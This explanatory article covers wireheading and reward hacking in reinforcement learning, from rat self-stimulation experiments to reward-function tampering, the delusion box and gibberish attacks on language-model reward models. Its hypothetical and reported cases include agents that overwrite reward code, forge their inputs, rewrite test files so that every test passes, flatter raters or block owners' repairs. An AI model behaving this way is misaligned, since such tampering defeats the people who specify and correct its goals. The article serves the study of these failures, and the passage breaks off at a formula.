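# Wireheading and AI-generated hyperporn as possible failures of reward-driven AI

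## Reward learning and the origin of the word wireheading

Wireheading means stimulating a reward mechanism directly, without achieving what the reward is meant to mark. The word comes from science fiction about people who run electric current into their own brains. AI researchers adopted it for machines that learn from a numerical reward and end up raising the number itself. Hyperporn is a looser, informal word for generated stimuli that trigger a reward mechanism far more strongly than anything natural does. It can refer to inputs that an AI makes for itself or to content that it makes for people, and these two uses raise different worries. Wireheading and hyperporn are both possible failures of systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial, error and reward.

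### How a machine learns from reward

A cleaning robot, for example, might get one point each time its camera reports that a piece of dirt has gone from the floor. The robot is the *agent*, the system that chooses actions and receives observations and reward. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action, here a neural network that turns a camera image into a motor command. The *reward signal* is the point, or the absence of a point, at each step, and the *reward function* is the code that computes it from the camera's report. The *intended task* is to get the floor clean, but the reward function can only use a measurement of whether it is clean.

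At first the network's commands are close to random, and the robot bumps into things. Occasionally it picks something up by chance and receives a point. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to make the commands that came before the point a little more likely in similar situations, and commands that lead to fewer points than usual a little less likely. After many thousands of rounds the robot cleans competently, even though nobody has written rules for how to clean.

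Many useful actions pay off only later, so the algorithm works to raise the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones usually counted for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward at the next step, $r_2$ is the reward at the step after that, and $\gamma$ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot can pick up one item now and another at the following step, or spend two steps driving to the kitchen and collect four items on the third. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the nearby items are worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and the kitchen items are worth 0.81 × 4 = 3.24, so going to the kitchen is better. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the values are 1.5 and 1, so staying is better. The closer the discount factor is to 1, the longer the robot can travel for a large reward and still come out ahead.

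This calculation doesn't include the actual state of the floor, so if the camera cannot see under the rug, dirt swept there earns the same point as dirt put in the bin. The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies — and experts are worried* (2021) gives a more obvious example, a kitchen robot that is rewarded for the amount of cleaning fluid it uses and so pours the fluid down the sink. Getting high reward in ways the designers did not intend is called *reward hacking*. Wireheading is a narrower term for cases where the agent acts on the process that produces the reward signal, though writers distinguish the two differently, and The Next Web uses both terms for the kitchen robot.

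"Reward" can play two roles here, and people who argue about wireheading sometimes switch between them. In the training described above, reward is an input to the algorithm that adjusts the network, and the network itself need never receive it. If the reward code is removed after training, the robot goes on cleaning as before, because reward's only lasting effect was on the network's settings. Suppose the robot could earn points by holding a photograph of a dirty floor in front of its camera and then taking it away. A robot of this first kind learns the trick only if it stumbles on it during training and the algorithm reinforces it.

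A second kind of robot has a model that predicts how much reward each possible sequence of actions would bring, and it carries out the sequence with the highest predicted total. This robot can choose to use the photograph without ever having been rewarded for doing so, as long as its model correctly predicts the points it would get. Engineers can build such a planner deliberately, but a trained network might also come to work this way without anyone designing it to. A trained system whose own goal is to get reward is called a *reward-seeker*. Researchers dispute whether ordinary training produces reward-seekers.

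Language models are trained in a similar way. A model first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model is the agent, its answer is the action and a score for the answer is the reward. For open-ended requests, the score often comes from a *reward model*, a second network that predicts human ratings. People read pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and the developers train the second network so that the gap between its two scores predicts how likely raters are to prefer one answer to the other. In the usual formula, equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means that raters would pick the higher-scoring answer about 88 per cent of the time. For programming and mathematics, the score more often comes from a program that runs the code against tests or compares the final answer with a known one. Developers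 also use other language models to grade answers against written criteria. All of these reward functions are software, and an agent with permission to edit files on the same computer may be able to access some of it.

### The rats in Montreal

The idea of getting a reward without doing the task is older than reward learning in AI. In 1953 James Olds, a young psychologist in Montreal, tried to put an electrode into a rat's midbrain, but it ended up well forward of its target. *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) tells the story, drawing on Norgren's years as a student in Olds's laboratory. Olds let the rat loose on a table top and switched the current on from time to time. He noticed that the rat kept returning to wherever it had been when the current came on, and when he changed the spot, the rat's preference changed too. Physiologists had already stimulated many of the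 same brain structures in cats without seeing this behavior. Norgren attributes the difference to training and interests. The physiologists were studying convulsions or the brain's control of the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the internal organs, whereas Olds had written his thesis on learning.

Olds and a graduate student, Peter Milner, then moved the test into a box with a lever. They published the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954). According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, for three hours each press sent a brief current through the electrode, and then for 30 minutes the lever did nothing. The experimenters divided the time into 30-second windows and counted those in which the rat pressed at least once. They classed a site as rewarding if the rat pressed more with the current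 than without it, and as punishing if it pressed less. Many sites had neither effect. The best results came from the septal area, a region just above the hypothalamus, and The Next Web quotes a rate from the paper of 1,920 presses an hour, about one every two seconds.

Four years later, *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gave a much fuller account. With no current, a rat in the box pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, mostly because the pedal lay in front of the only opening it could look out of, and five times an hour or fewer after that. With a rewarding current, the rate rose to 200 or more an hour. Rats with electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus often pressed about 5,000 times an hour, and rats with electrodes in one region of the midbrain pressed as many as 7,000 times. Olds also made rats cross an electrified grid to get from one lever to another. Well-fed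 rats put up with far more painful foot shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for a meal.

The small box itself might have made the rats press compulsively. To test this, Olds put the pedal at the far end of a maze. On the first run of each day, before any stimulation, his rats averaged over 100 seconds on day one, then about 50, 30 and 12 on the following days. He took this to mean that the animal was heading for its goal. The times rule out a compulsion tied to the box, but they fit a well-drilled habit about as well as a plan, so the maze doesn't show which of the two kinds of robot a rat more resembles.

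Whether the rats ever had enough depended on where the electrode was. Olds describes a rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus that pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. A rat with an electrode in the septal area, the site named in the title of the famous first paper, pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had the lever for one hour or all 24.

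AI researchers tend to leave out that detail when they retell the story. AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles on AI risk, writes that some of the rats kept pressing until they died of hunger or thirst. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) says that self-stimulation completely displaced the rat's interest in food, water, sex and sleep and led to an early death. According to The Next Web, no rats died in the original experiments. The starvation comes from later studies, including one in 1971, in which rats that had to choose between stimulation and food kept choosing stimulation.

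A more recent paper, *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, claims to refute the idea that such stimulation overrides the need to eat. Its rats received current in the same reward pathway continuously for up to six weeks. They lost weight at first, stabilised within one to three weeks and then gained weight while the current was still running. But they did not have to work for the current or give up a meal to get it. The result shows that the stimulation does not in itself ruin health, but it does little to weaken the findings of the forced-choice studies.

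### Electrodes in people, and wanting without liking

Starting in the early 1950s, the American psychiatrist Robert Heath put electrodes into patients' brains, and he later let some of them stimulate themselves. His best-known subject, "B-19", was a 24-year-old man with severe depression and epilepsy. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath as reporting that the man stimulated his septal region 1,200 times in one three-hour session and 1,500 and 900 times on two other occasions, and protested whenever the device was taken away. Heath was trying to change the man's sexual orientation. The Next Web finds no evidence that he succeeded and calls the episode an ethical and scientific disaster.

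What B-19 felt is less clear. Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, report pleasure, euphoria and relaxation. According to Gizmodo, the psychologist Kent Berridge reviewed the records in 2004 and concluded that the man had enjoyed himself less than his frequent button-pressing implied. Heath (1963), in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, gives this doubt some support. He describes two patients and notes that people will stimulate a site at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

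*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a later case, in which a 48-year-old woman found that the electrode doctors had implanted in her thalamus to treat chronic pain also produced erotic sensations. She began to use it compulsively. According to a passage from the report quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she kept the current at 75 per cent of its maximum and often added short bursts at full strength, which aroused her but did not bring orgasm. While the current ran, her left side weakened and lost sensation.

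Berridge's reading of B-19 is part of a larger body of research on whether wanting and liking are one process in the brain. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence that they are two. The early experiments measured liking by rats' facial expressions, because rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. Many scientists then believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger, produced pleasure. Berridge and his collaborators destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant regions of some rats' brains. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they still licked their lips as normal rats do when the experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food, but they showed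 no sign of liking it more.

Studies in humans support the same conclusion. People with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, give normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes even when they are too apathetic to seek such things out. Robinson and Berridge also cite an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless but pressed the cocaine button more often.

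Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, calls the dissociation between pursuing a reward and enjoying it "apparent" and argues that evolution would do better to specify each reward once, so that a single specification drives both. That argument from economy is reasonable, but it must be reconciled with rats that enjoy sugar and will not cross a cage for it. The question need not be settled for machines, because calling a program a wirehead implies only that its behaviour has come to depend on the reward signal, not that it enjoys anything. Yampolskiy, who compares the animal and machine cases at length, knows of no way to make a computer feel pleasure in the human sense.

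### Niven's wireheads and Tinbergen's gulls

The science fiction writer Larry Niven coined the word "wirehead", although AISafety.info and Yampolskiy both trace the term to the rat experiments, where the idea originated. The word first appeared in a novella published in *Galaxy* in January 1969 as "The Organleggers" and now known as "Death by Ecstasy". In the story, a man is found dead in a locked apartment in Los Angeles with a droud, a small transformer, plugged into the back of his head. He has apparently starved to death while the current ran into his brain's pleasure centre. The popular picture of a wirehead blissfully wasting away while plugged in owes at least as much to Niven's story as to the rat experiments in Montreal.

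Niven's wire bypasses the senses. At about the time of Olds's experiments, the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen was studying how an artificial object can provoke unusually strong responses in an animal through its senses, without surgery. Many instinctive acts have a specific trigger, and Psych Web defines a *supernormal stimulus* as an exaggerated version of the trigger that draws a stronger response than the normal one. For instance, a newly hatched gull chick begs for food by pecking at its parent's bill. In 1950 Tinbergen and a colleague, Perdeck, reported that chicks peck faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes at the end than at the bill.

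The rod looks very little like a gull and provides no food, but it has more of whatever the pecking response depends on. The Next Web mentions fast food and pornography as possible human equivalents. Hyperporn, in the sense of content that an AI makes for people, extends that suggestion to material that a machine has optimised for the response. Later experiments found that the chicks, at least, quickly adjust their pecking as they gain experience.

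## What counts as wireheading in a machine

The current in Niven's story goes straight into the brain, whereas Tinbergen's red rod works through the chick's eyes. Engineers can draw this distinction more finely in a machine, because they can list every step between the world and the reward signal. The cleaning robot's camera turns the state of the floor, $s$, into an image, $o = O(s)$, and the reward function turns the image into a number, $r = R(o)$. The designers would like to reward the state of the floor itself by an ideal rule, $R^*(s)$, but nobody has managed to write that rule down, so the robot gets $R(O(s))$ instead.

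As long as the two rise and fall together, a robot that collects points also cleans. They can come apart in several places.

| What breaks | What the cleaning robot does | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| The rule never matched the task | Empties its bin onto the floor and picks up the same dirt again | Specification gaming |
| The inputs stop tracking the floor | Holds a photograph of a dirty floor up to its camera, then takes it away | Input tampering |
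| The rule changes | Edits the code so that every image earns a point | Reward-function tampering |
| The number changes after the rule has computed it | Writes a huge value into the memory that holds its points | Reward-function tampering, or wireheading in the narrowest sense |
| The people who correct the rule change | Stops its owner from fixing the code | Feedback tampering |

An agent *wireheads* when it raises its reward signal by acting on the process that produces the signal, instead of doing the intended task. All the rows describe reward hacking, and by this definition all except the one about the bin also describe wireheading. Other writers define the word differently, mostly because they want to use it for a different purpose.

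### Changing the rule, the inputs or the people

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which it would receive if the reward function captured the task. The designer hopes that the reward function will match the intended one, at least eventually, as long as certain assumptions hold, such as that the agent will leave the source code alone. The agent tampers with the reward function when it influences that function by violating one of those assumptions.

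A small grid world shows why they define tampering by conditions. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its reward is

$$R = a \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + b \times (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

The designers want the agent to collect diamonds and no rocks, so the reward per diamond, $a$, should be 1 and the reward per rock, $b$, should be −1. The program starts out rewarding rocks by mistake. A user stands on one tile and corrects both values if the agent visits. On two other tiles, the agent can flip $a$ and $b$ itself. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1, but an agent that has set both values to 1 receives 3. A reward maximiser therefore does best by setting both values to 1 and collecting everything. An agent could also avoid the user and keep gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering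 too, even though the agent changes no code, because the designers were relying on the visit to correct the reward.

Input tampering leaves the reward function unchanged. Everitt and colleagues define it by the relation between the reward function's input and the features of the world that matter for the task. An agent tampers when it pushes that relation outside the range the designers intended. This can happen even when the sensor works correctly, as when a camera accurately records a photograph held up to it. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera sees, but the relation stays within the intended range. In one of their hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. In another version of the grid world, the agent can see only four tiles and can tape pictures of diamonds over its lens. It earns the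 most reward by covering its view of all four tiles with these pictures and then going to the goal area.

A fake diamond only has to pass for a real one. Hyperporn, in the sense of inputs that an AI makes for itself, would score higher than any real diamond could.

The two kinds of tampering also differ in how easily engineers can inspect the link each one breaks. A reward function is a program, so engineers can run it on any input and see what reward it gives. They cannot test the relation between the world and a camera image this way, because they cannot put the world into every possible state and take a picture.

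Many reward functions depend on people, who supply ratings or rewrite a faulty rule. Everitt and colleagues use the term *feedback tampering* for interference with how a reward function learns or gets updated, and they treat it as part of reward-function tampering. In their example, a machine that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update, which sets the reward permanently to maximum.

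Human preferences make this category much harder to define. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, point out that any objective has to exist physically, either in a computer or in someone's head. They imagine a traffic system that could please its users by giving good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, describe a personal assistant that gets its user hooked on addictive games, because a hooked user is easier to predict and satisfy. The user's high ratings may be sincere, but Kumar and colleagues can still call them corrupt by comparing them with the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation. However, nobody can observe a person's idealised preferences, and good advice also changes what people want.

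### Rival definitions

In *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), AI safety writer Stuart Armstrong seeks a definition that does not depend on a diagram of one particular machine. The paper starts with an AI whose task is to raise air pressure. Armstrong thinks the AI would clearly be wireheading if it rewrote its reward counter, threatened the people who set its reward, took over the world's barometers or built a small pressurised dome around each one. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would also be unwanted, but it seems different because it changes the whole atmosphere, which is what the designers wanted to affect. The other plans change only some small thing that was supposed to measure it. On Armstrong's definition, an agent wireheads if it leaves the implicit goal alone and interferes with a "narrow measurement channel" that was supposed to track that goal, so that the channel no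 longer tracks it.

A counter, a sensor and a frightened supervisor can all be narrow channels, so the definition covers every kind of tampering in the table without listing them. It also depends explicitly on what the designers want. Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, describes an AI that gets its reward when a human tester presses a button, and that tricks the tester into pressing it. This looks like wireheading, but if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector and the researchers want the button pressed so that the inspector will go away, the same software is doing its job.

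*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) starts from how the machine is built. In textbook reinforcement learning, an agent's actions affect only the state of the world, and it cannot alter the channels that deliver its observations and rewards. The paper calls such an agent *dualistic*. A real robot is *embedded*, meaning that its camera, code and memory are part of the world it acts on. The paper models partially embedded agents, which fall between the two, and identifies six things besides the state of the world that they might alter: the reward signal, the reward function, the observation, the process that generates observations, the agent's belief about the world and the procedure that updates the belief.

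What an agent has a reason to tamper with depends on what its reward is based on. An agent rewarded for its observations has a reason to fake them, whereas one rewarded directly for the true state of the world would gain nothing by doing so. If the reward depends on the agent's beliefs, a cleaning robot, for example, has no reason to avoid seeing dirt, but it might edit its own memory to hold whichever belief earns the most reward.

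Majha and colleagues define wireheading formally by comparing sets of policies. An agent is *wirehead-vulnerable* if its policies differ from those of a dualistic agent in every environment that is not too simple, and strongly wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets have no policy in common. Under this definition, any action on something other than the state of the world counts as wireheading. They admit that this is too broad, because it includes an agent that repairs a faulty reward function or improves its own way of observing, such as a robot that wipes its lens to find more dirt.

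They also treat wireheading and specification gaming as separate problems, and conjecture that there are no other ways for an agent's goals to diverge from its designers'. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, arrange the terms differently. They make wireheading a subset of reward hacking, the part in which the agent tampers with the observation channel. An action $a$ that leads to a state $s'$ is "task-focused" if

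$$O(o \mid s', a) = O(o \mid s'),$$

where $O$ is now the probability of getting observation $o$. Once the resulting state of the world is known, knowing the action should say nothing more about what the agent will observe. An agent wireheads when it exploits an action that fails this test. Africa and Ting study language models that grade their own answers and receive the grade as reward, and there the test works well. The grade is whatever the model chose to write, however good or bad the answer was.

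However, the test does not detect the photograph trick. Once the robot holds the photograph in front of the lens, the photograph is part of the state $s'$, and the image depends on $s'$ exactly as it did before. The trick counts as task-focused unless $s'$ includes only the features that matter for the task, a restriction that Everitt and colleagues built into their definition.

Africa and Ting also define the larger class, reward hacking, too loosely. They describe it as exploiting a reward function that correctly measures what it was designed to measure, and tampering could hardly be a subset of that. Their claim that tampering is a subset makes sense if reward hacking has a wider meaning. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, defines it as optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward and doing poorly on the true reward. This definition doesn't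 specify why the two rewards differ, so it can cover a forged input as well as a faulty rule.

The post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses the term most narrowly, reserving "wireheading" for direct tampering with the signal as it enters the learning algorithm. In its human parallels, virtual reality is input tampering, meditation is reward-function tampering, and only something like a dopamine agonist, a drug that acts on the brain's dopamine receptors, is wireheading. One commenter would call all three wireheading, arguing that the same design could prevent them. Others disputed whether it could.

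A commenter on *Defining AI wireheading* asked why anyone should distinguish wireheading from other reward hacking, since the fix is always a reward function that matches the real goal. Majha and colleagues, and Africa and Ting, give a good reason for the distinction. A better reward function would have stopped the robot from emptying its bin, but even a perfect one is no use if the robot can overwrite it.

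### Six hard cases

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play for the score, which the researchers had assumed would reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets, timing its laps to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way around the track, yet scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. This is reward hacking rather than wireheading, because the game counted hits correctly throughout and the researchers had picked the wrong thing to count.

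Armstrong agrees, but less firmly. Going around and hitting targets is most of what there is to do in CoastRunners, so the score is not narrow compared with the game. If an agent ran up points by going in circles in one corner of a much richer game, such as SimCity, Armstrong would be more inclined to call that wireheading. This looks like a flaw in the test of scale, because the agent would interfere with the scoring no more than the boat did.

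*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it maximum reward. The paper lists this as a sensory error and reserves "wireheading" for a separate example in which an intelligent agent hijacks its reward channel. The robot's first short circuit is an accident, but if its policy keeps taking it back to the shower because of the reward, it is wireheading, whether or not it has any model of why the shower produces reward.

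The delusion box, from Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), is a programmable filter between an agent and its world. At each step the world produces an observation, the filter can change it, and the agent sees only the result. The agent writes the filter's program as part of its action. At the start, the filter passes everything through unchanged.

Ring and Orseau consider a reward maximiser whose reward, a number from 0 to 1, arrives as part of the observation. It will program the box to show a reward of 1 for ever, and it need not be certain that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to there being a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if there is one and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if a world without a box would always pay the full 1.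 So the agent will use the box, at the latest, once

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

For an agent that expects an average of 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent pursuing a goal defined by its observations would also use the box. So would an agent that tries to predict its inputs, since it could make them perfectly predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge would not keep using the box, because the inputs it faked would hide the part of the world it has most to learn about.

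The reward maximiser in the delusion box is wireheading. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) calls the case a precise analogy to the rat at its lever, but adds that the analogy is less exact for agents without a reward signal. The kind of tampering depends on how the reward reaches the agent. In Ring and Orseau's version, the reward passes through the box's filter, so the agent can forge the reward and still see everything else accurately. Everitt and colleagues put the reward function inside the box with the agent, so the agent forges the function's inputs.

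A language model that edits its grader is wireheading if the grader produces its reward. For example, a model that is learning to program tampers with its reward function if it rewrites the test file so that every test passes. If it leaves the tests alone and submits code that recognises them and returns the expected answers, it is only reward hacking, since the tests run as written. After training has ended, the same edit to the test file may not affect any reward signal. The post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates "task gaming", in which a model cheats on the task in front of it, from behaviour that training reinforces because a faulty reward function scores it highly. Under that distinction, an edit after training is task gaming.

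A model that flatters its rater is usually hacking its reward without tampering. The rater already liked compliments, and the model has found a flaw in the measure, as the boat did with the lagoon. Flattery becomes feedback tampering if it changes the rater, for instance by wearing down their judgement until worse answers get good marks. Armstrong's definition probably covers flattery even when the rater is unchanged, because using a compliment to make a bad answer look good is similar to tricking a tester into pressing the button, which manipulates a narrow channel.

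A person who takes a drug for pleasure is wireheading in the original sense, because the drug acts directly on the brain's reward system. Both Everitt and colleagues and Majha and colleagues use hedonic drugs as an example. But nobody designed the person, so it is unclear what the intended task is. One commenter on Armstrong's post about the beholder argued that people who take heroin because they want to feel good are getting what they want, and are wireheads only from an evolutionary point of view or in onlookers' opinion. Armstrong mostly agreed, but replied that addicts sometimes prefer not to have the drug, and described a minor addiction to news that had led to things Armstrong did not want to do before, during or afterwards. Drug use can therefore be a failure by the person's own standards. AISafety.info also records the word being used for an AI that drugs people to make them happy,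 where the reward mechanism belongs to the people and not to the AI.

### Accident and intent

All of these definitions depend on what the designers intended, or on some substitute for it, because without an intended task there is nothing to bypass. They differ on whether the agent must bypass the task deliberately.

In the corrupted-channel paper, Everitt and colleagues ask how an agent can learn when it cannot trust its rewards. The cause of the corruption doesn't matter for this question, so they describe every failure by a corruption function, which takes the true reward in a given state and returns the reward the agent observes. In the shower, the function returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The racing boat and the deliberate hijacker are described the same way. Without further information, the robot can't tell which of its rewards are false. If it leaves the shower and bakes cakes,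 the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one.

By 2021 the question had become whether an agent has an *instrumental goal* to tamper, which makes an isolated accident much less important. Everitt and colleagues say an agent has this goal if it can tamper and tampering would raise its observed reward. Although they call it a goal, their definition concerns causes and effects, and the agent need not have formed a plan. They leave open how much reasoning an agent would need to act on such a goal. Majha and colleagues consider only wireheading that happens "intentionally" or by design, but by this they mean that exploitation is the rational choice, and they formally define it only in terms of policies.

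Another commenter on *Defining AI wireheading* defined wireheading by the agent's aim. The agent must have learned a goal that concerns its own workings, such as the number in a particular reward counter. On this definition, a robot that hit on the photograph by chance during training and acquired the habit would not be a wirehead, but a robot that worked out the trick in order to get points would be.

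Judging by behaviour is more practical, because anyone can watch a robot return to the shower, whereas finding out what it is aiming at means understanding how its policy works. But we then learn less from the label. If the owner repairs the sensor, a robot with only a habit might do nothing, while a reward-seeker might have a reason to prevent the repair.

### Where the boundary stays vague

Kumar and colleagues note that tampering is tricky to define precisely, even though people have clear intuitions about particular cases. Much of the difficulty is in deciding where the world ends and the measuring process begins, which Majha and colleagues call a difficult modelling choice. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, Everitt and colleagues can call certain moves reward-function tampering only because they have specified which tiles represent the reward function. Otherwise, those moves would just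 be a way to get high reward.

Sweeping dirt under a rug is hard to classify as either specification gaming or input tampering. Like the photograph, it makes the house look cleaner on camera than it is. The camera could never see under rugs, so the relation between dirt and image is arguably unchanged, which makes it specification gaming. But the robot has also moved the dirt to a place where the image no longer tracks it, which sounds like input tampering. The answer depends on the range of conditions in which the designers intended the image to track the dirt, and few designers will have considered this case.

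Researchers have run into the same problem in practice. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was learning from human ratings to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the evaluator into thinking it had a grip. Krakovna and colleagues list this under errors in human feedback, and Africa and Ting cite it as reward hacking in contrast to wireheading. It would fit the 2021 definition of input tampering just as well. Everitt and colleagues are not entirely consistent on this point. They first say that reward tampering excludes gaming, but later call input tampering a variety of gaming.

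Armstrong accepts that some cases will always be ambiguous, as in his dome example. Putting a small dome around each barometer is wireheading, but enclosing the whole planet in one dome and pumping in extra air is not. If the small domes grow and merge, there is no obvious point at which building them stops being wireheading. One reply to the post is that no reasonably simple goal would lead an agent to build medium-sized domes, since it would build small ones to get high readings or the big one to get high pressure. That may be true of an ideal optimiser with a simple goal, but a trained network could have a jumble of habits instead, in which case its behaviour might not clearly fit either case.

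## Hyperporn as an input made to maximise reward

Sexual arousal evolved as a response to potential partners, but a picture on a screen can trigger it with no partner present. The viewer's reward system works normally, and only the input is artificial. If a program could make pictures, measure the viewer's response to each, and keep adjusting the pictures to make the response stronger, it would produce hyperporn.

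The nearest existing examples of hyperporn for people may be AI companions, which *Irresistible by Design* (2025) describes as supernormal stimuli. Hyperporn that an AI makes for its own reward function is easier to study, because the function's output is a number that researchers can read.

The cleaning robot's reward is $r = R(o)$, where $o$ is the image it receives. An electrode corresponds to overwriting $r$, whereas machine hyperporn is the image $o$ that makes $R(o)$ largest, with $R$ unchanged. Unlike an electrode, hyperporn cannot raise the reward above the highest value that $R$ can give. If a spotless floor already earns that value, a manufactured image can only equal it.

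A robot is wireheading if it points its own camera at images made to maximise its reward. A language model that writes strange text to get a high score from a reward model is only hacking its reward. But both involve the same search for a high-scoring input, so experiments on reward models are relevant to both.

### A score outside its training range

Suppose people rate photographs of rooms, and a network learns from the ratings to score the robot's work. It comes to rely on two features: $a$, how much the floor shines, and $b$, how free it is of clutter. The learned score is

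$$R = 2a + b.$$

In real photographs, both features lie between 0 and 1, so the best possible room scores 2 + 1 = 3. A generator that can produce any image can exceed those limits. It might fill the picture with a pattern of glare that no floor could give off, so that $a = 10$. With $b = 1$, the score is 21, seven times that of the best real room. Tidiness then hardly affects the score, since the same glare with $b = 0$ would still score 20. Each pixel has a maximum brightness, but a feature can combine evidence from thousands of pixels, so an image can push the feature far beyond its natural range while every pixel stays within its limit.

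The network's rule is accurate for real rooms, but ratings of real rooms can't distinguish $2a + b$ from other rules that agree with it there, such as $2\min(a, 1) + b$, which stops counting shine at 1. For the image full of glare, this second rule gives 3 instead of 21. Another million photographs of ordinary rooms would not help to choose between the two. The rule a network learns depends partly on its design and earlier training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some of the biases in reward models to the text-prediction stage that comes before they learn from ratings. It reveals such biases with questions like "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?"

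This kind of error does no harm until something searches for it. A robot that could only choose among real rooms would do well with $2a + b$. Ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the error either if the test photographs also came from real rooms.

### Inputs synthesised to excite a network

Researchers have known for over a decade how to search for an input that maximises a chosen output of a network. For an image, they calculate whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise that output, change all the pixels a little in the helpful direction, and repeat. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026) recounts the early history. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice could make a network misclassify an image. The following year, Goodfellow and colleagues explained that many tiny changes add up when an input has many dimensions.

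The same technique can produce a supernormal stimulus. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies it to TRIBE v2, a network that predicts human brain activity. An image optimised to activate the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex that responds strongly to faces, produced a predicted response about four times as strong as a portrait photograph did. Because the response was not measured in anyone's brain, the result is better evidence about networks than about people.

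Reward models have the same weakness, even when they do well on standard tests. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked the model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. They had a second language model write ordinary text, then swapped its tokens (the word fragments that language models work with) for others according to a fixed scheme, so the reward model received gibberish. They used the reward model's scores as the reward for training the second model.

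The gibberish scored an average of 33.64 under one swapping scheme and 43.78 under a second, while reference answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 17.48. Under the first scheme, 97.6 per cent of the gibberish responses outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt, and under the second all of them did. By the usual formula for converting scores into preferences, the second scheme's average lead of 26.3 points implies that human raters would prefer the gibberish by more than 200 billion to one. The network computes the scores correctly, but nothing in its training pushed it to score this kind of text low.

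One remedy is to find such answers first and train on them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a policy to look for answers that one reward model scores highly and another does not. It keeps the answers on which the two models disagree significantly more than on ordinary answers, and trains the reward model to score them lower. In the cleaning example, this would mean showing raters the glare and recording their low marks. This corrects the scores for glare, but a new search can then exploit other features that the ratings don't cover.

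### Over-optimised reward models

The attack on the top-ranked model was deliberate, but ordinary training can run into the same problem because it also pushes the score up. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an early case in which a GPT model learned from a reward model that scored how positive its text was. Descriptions of wedding parties scored unusually well, and the GPT model began to steer its text towards a wedding party whatever the prompt. This failure is milder than the gibberish because people do write about weddings, so the model had found the highest-scoring kind of natural text.

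To study the effect systematically, researchers need to know the true reward, which is hard to get from human preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model and trained a weaker proxy on its judgements. They then optimised a language model against the proxy and tracked its scores from both reward models. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), optimising too hard against an imperfect proxy can eventually lower the gold score. This happens in reinforcement learning and also in *best-of-n* sampling, where a model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one.

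Researchers usually measure how hard they have pushed by the *KL divergence* between the optimised policy $\pi$ and the model it started from, $\pi_0$:

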